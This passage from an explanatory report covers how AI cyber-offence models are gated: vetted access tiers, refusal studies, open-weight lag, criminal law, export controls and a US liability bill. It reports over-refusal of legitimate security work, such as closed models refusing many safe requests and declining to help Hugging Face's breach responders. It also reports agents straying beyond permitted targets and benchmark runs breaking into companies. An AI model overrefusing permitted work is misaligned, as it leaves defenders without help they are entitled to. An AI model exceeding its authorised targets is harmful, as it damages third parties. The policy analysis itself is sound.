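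Legitimate users of the free version lost more. A student, or a consultant who tests small charities' networks, must now qualify as a verified company, switch to another tool or use a fork, which ThreatBook warns may be unsafe.

### Vetted access to models

In April 2026 Anthropic did not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Everyone else benefited only when one of these organisations fixed software that they also used.

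Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If that advantage is small, defenders outside Glasswing lost less than it seemed, because they mostly need to find and fix flaws. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that Glasswing members can still use abilities that the public models might block.

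OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and covers work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for approved people whose work includes writing exploits or imitating attackers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as building a chain of exploits.

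| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, Blue is almost the same as no special access. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) describes the same pattern in the next generation of models. In a test of remote exploits, GPT-6 Astra refused every task under Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test must have had about 20. These are OpenAI's own tests of the work Blue is meant to exclude, and they don't show how much Blue helps with code review or incident response.

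OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November 2026, with the rest to follow within weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that all Red customers got the older GPT-5.6-Cyber the same day. GPT-6 Cyber's "Critical" rating is OpenAI's highest. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, a model reaches it if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

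Each developer sets its own thresholds for extra safeguards. Amazon's threshold counts only the help a model gives beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Each free framework available to attackers therefore makes the next model look slightly less dangerous. Critics of marginal-risk estimates object to this shifting baseline.

Daybreak users must verify their identity and sign legal statements about how they will use the models. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, which makes a stolen password less useful. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added monitoring for cyber tasks, checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is allowed to do, and limits on requests that could severely harm essential services. By default, software can call the model only from approved networks.

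Vetting the user doesn't stop the agent from going outside its permitted targets. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of OpenAI's test runs, while GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. The researcher whose ARTEX benchmark run broke into WorkOS would probably have passed an identity check.

Defenders complain mainly about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many faced high refusal rates across the leading models. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them behind attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI has set aside $1 billion to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with few resources, but a town hall with no security staff would still have nobody to use the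 model.

### When should an agent refuse?

Vetting controls access based on who the user is. A model can also accept or refuse individual requests, and in 2026 two groups published tests of how well models do this.

Eliot Jones, who also worked on ARTEMIS, and three colleagues proposed that an agent should look at the target before deciding. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, point out that models mostly react to how a request looks. That leads them to refuse people who are testing their own practice systems and to help others attack real ones. Under the proposal, the agent first examines the target to work out what it is, and then applies one of three rules:

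- For government, healthcare, power grid and transport systems, it always refuses.
- For obvious practice targets, such as CTF servers, it always helps.
- For everything else, it weighs the context.

The group tested eight models from American companies on web-hacking tasks. To score usefulness, they multiplied the share of practice tasks a model could solve by the share it would attempt when the practice target looked official. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74%, mainly because it rarely refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two GPT models scored zero because they refused every time.

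The researchers then built realistic targets from the always-refuse category. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, which had turned down every harmless page, never refused these targets. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time, but usually without checking the target first. A model checked the target and then refused, as the proposal requires, in only 18 of 800 runs.

The proposal's categories would not have stopped most of the attacks that used ARTEX and Cairn. Foreign ministries are on the always-refuse list, but banks, online retailers, payment companies and universities are in the category where refusal depends on context. The list also blocks hospitals' own testers, even though hospitals are frequent victims of ransomware. Jones and colleagues call the list a starting point and accept that an agent can't reliably verify permission. An agent may be able to tell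 who owns a server, but not whether the owner agreed to the test. Owners could perhaps publish a notice on their own systems naming approved testers, though an intruder who already controlled the system could forge one.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how close a model's answer would bring someone to an attack. Using 430 vulnerable programs, the researchers asked ten models to explain a flaw, write a proof of concept and write an exploit. Security experts scored each proof of concept from 1, which shows only that a flaw is reachable, to 4, which amounts to a working attack. The researchers counted all explanations, along with proofs of concept scored 1 or 2, as safe. They counted higher-scoring proofs of concept and all exploits as risky.

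They checked the scale by giving two models finished proofs of concept to turn into exploits. At level 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with the proof and 15 without it. At level 3, the proof helped less, raising the model's successes from 14 to 17 out of 24. Pairs of experts disagreed about 18% of the time on which side of the line a proof belonged.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused and had the highest success rates on both kinds of task. Saebo and colleagues found closed models refusing too much, whereas Jones and colleagues had found some that refused too little on realistic targets. The two studies used different tests and models, so their results don't establish a trend, but neither found a model that distinguished well between risky and safe requests.

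Over-refusal by AI models has already hurt one victim of an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, leading models would not help Hugging Face's responders with critical parts of the defence, so the responders ran open-weight models instead. Many other victims would lack the staff and hardware to do that during an emergency.

Authorised testers and criminals both need working exploits, so a rule about content can't separate them. Vetting is better suited to that problem, which is why OpenAI limits the models that will produce exploits to users vetted through Daybreak Red.

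### How long a gate on a model lasts

Restricting access to one company's model protects victims only until attackers can download an equally capable one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated that delay in October. Daniel Fabian, who heads Google's red teams, had forecast in August in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (2026) that open-weight models would match that month's best AI hacking ability within 6 to 12 months. He expects criminals to remove any safeguards the models come with.

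If Epoch's estimate holds, attackers will have an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber by about June 2027. A model that is unusually far ahead may take longer to match. But attackers don't need the best model to do damage, and most of the ARTEX operators Check Point studied used cheap Chinese models.

The delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix software. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and the company reported 304 critical Linux findings to maintainers with proposed patches. These fixes also protect people without access to the model, if they install them. Many owners install patches slowly, as PHP2Shell showed, and would waste much of a six-month head start.

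### Fussell's case for private circles

In an essay for IBM, Patrick Fussell writes that he used to think sharing attack techniques among professionals usually did more good than harm, provided authors thought about their audience. He now argues that every blog post, code repository and conference talk can become training data for models, which then help people who could not have used the original. He therefore expects the best new work to move to invitation-only groups, while basic material for beginners stays public.

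Fussell sees early signs of this in talks that leave out the code and in tools that reach only known testers. SC Media's *Former IBM X-Force Red leaders launch AI-powered offensive cybersecurity startup* describes a company that fits his forecast, RemoteThreat, which sells an AI platform for planning and running attacks only to vetted large companies, defence contractors and US government customers. Some of the government customers are meant to use it against adversaries, so the vetting separates approved attackers from unapproved ones, as well as testers from criminals.

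Fussell does not measure how much public writing helps a model, but the 2024 Illinois experiment supports him. GPT-4 exploited most of the flaws when it had their public descriptions and hardly any without them, so published text can help an agent that only reads it. But system owners also learn what to fix from these descriptions, so withholding them would hurt the owners too.

People who use public tools for learning and defence have a strong reply, and Fussell concedes part of it. Newcomers would find it harder to enter the field, and companies that build attack detection from public research would have to pay for private partnerships. He thinks defenders in trusted groups would gain, because they would learn about techniques earlier and criminals would learn about them later. But a hospital in a poor country is unlikely to be in such a group or to employ anyone who is. Intezer's discovery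 of Lazarus malware also depended on a public code library that the hackers had copied.

Secrecy would also have done little against the attacks of 2026. ARTEX operators mostly relied on leaked passwords and well-known weaknesses, which models had already learned about. Cairn's agents found the MONAI Label flaw themselves. Private material also leaks, as happened when hackers stole FireEye's testing tools. Fussell's argument works best for a new technique against software that nobody has patched yet, where a delay of months matters and few defenders could act on the details anyway.

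### Criminal law on making and sharing tools

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty opened for signature in 2001, commits its members to making certain acts crimes. Article 6 covers producing, selling, obtaining or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access. It applies only to people who act intentionally and without right, and who intend the program to be used for such an offence.

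The drafters considered covering only programs with no lawful use, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove that a program had none. They also rejected covering every program that a criminal might use. They compromised on programs designed or adapted "primarily" for committing an offence. Article 6 creates no liability where the purpose is not criminal, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Members can also opt out of most of the article.

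Article 6 would probably not have covered ARTEX's release, because Autumn-27 published it for penetration tests and nothing public shows that Autumn-27 wanted anyone to commit a crime with it. The people who downloaded it to rob banks had that intent, but they were also guilty of the break-ins, so the article adds little against them. China has not joined the convention, but its criminal code punishes serious cases of supplying tools made specially for intrusion, or of supplying any tool to someone the supplier knows is using it for intrusion. That might apply to a developer there, depending on how a court viewed a tool that testers also use.

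British law goes further than Article 6. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking offences. The supplier doesn't have to want the crime to happen. Section 3A has no explicit exception for security testing, but prosecution guidance lists factors to consider, such as whether people widely use the program for lawful purposes and whether it is sold through legitimate channels.

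Under the British rule, the date on which someone offers a tool matters. When Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July, a developer could plausibly have expected mostly testers to use it. After CrowdStrike's report of 7 October, someone in Britain who kept improving a fork and offering it to strangers would find that harder to claim. However, the Act doesn't define "likely", and a fork's owner could answer that most downloads were lawful. Germany's equivalent offence is narrower. In 2009 its Constitutional Court held that the offence covers tools with both lawful and criminal uses only if their makers intended criminal use and the program or its marketing shows that intent. ARTEX would almost certainly have fallen outside the German offence.

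### Export control

Export controls don't depend on criminal intent. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods that need an export licence. In December 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how programs run. The main worry was companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The controls cover the systems that generate, operate or deliver such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

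When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls in May 2015, security researchers and companies objected. To explain a flaw to a software maker abroad, a researcher may have to describe how to exploit it, which could count as exporting controlled technology. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. The department dropped the draft, and the United States sought to renegotiate the controls with the other members.

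The December 2017 changes exempted technology shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the wording from operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", so that the controls would cover fewer ordinary tools. The United States applied its own version of the controls in 2022, with further exceptions for most security work.

The Wassenaar controls would not have covered the free version of ARTEX, because they exempt software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. A closed edition loses that exemption, so if a government decided that its exploits met the definition of intrusion software, a seller in a member country could need a licence to supply ARTEX Pro to a vetted bank abroad. A developer who published the same code for everyone would not need one. The exemption protects open research, but it means the controls do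 not apply to the kind of release that put ARTEX in attackers' hands. ThreatBook has its offices in China and Singapore, neither of which belongs to the arrangement, although Singapore keeps a similar control list.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would make people liable for what their agents do. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the bill on 1 October, six days before CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to the Korean attacks.

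According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, someone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The bill would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

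Hawley and Murphy have large AI companies in mind, and it is uncertain whether the developer of a scaffold with no model of its own would count as the developer of an agent. Autumn-27 plainly knew that ARTEX could hack, but even if scaffold developers do count, it is hard to say what a reasonable safeguard would be in code that any user can edit. A US court would also struggle to enforce a judgment against a pseudonymous developer abroad. It could do so much more easily against American researchers who publish a scaffold such as ARTEMIS, and the fear of a lawsuit might stop some of them from publishing.

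The rule for operators would fill a clearer gap. Existing US law mostly punishes people who access a computer intentionally. That fits the Korean attacker but not a researcher whose benchmark run accidentally breaks into a company, as happened to WorkOS. Under the bill, prosecutors could ask whether running ARTEX with a route to the open internet was reckless. The bill is unlikely to pass for now because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.
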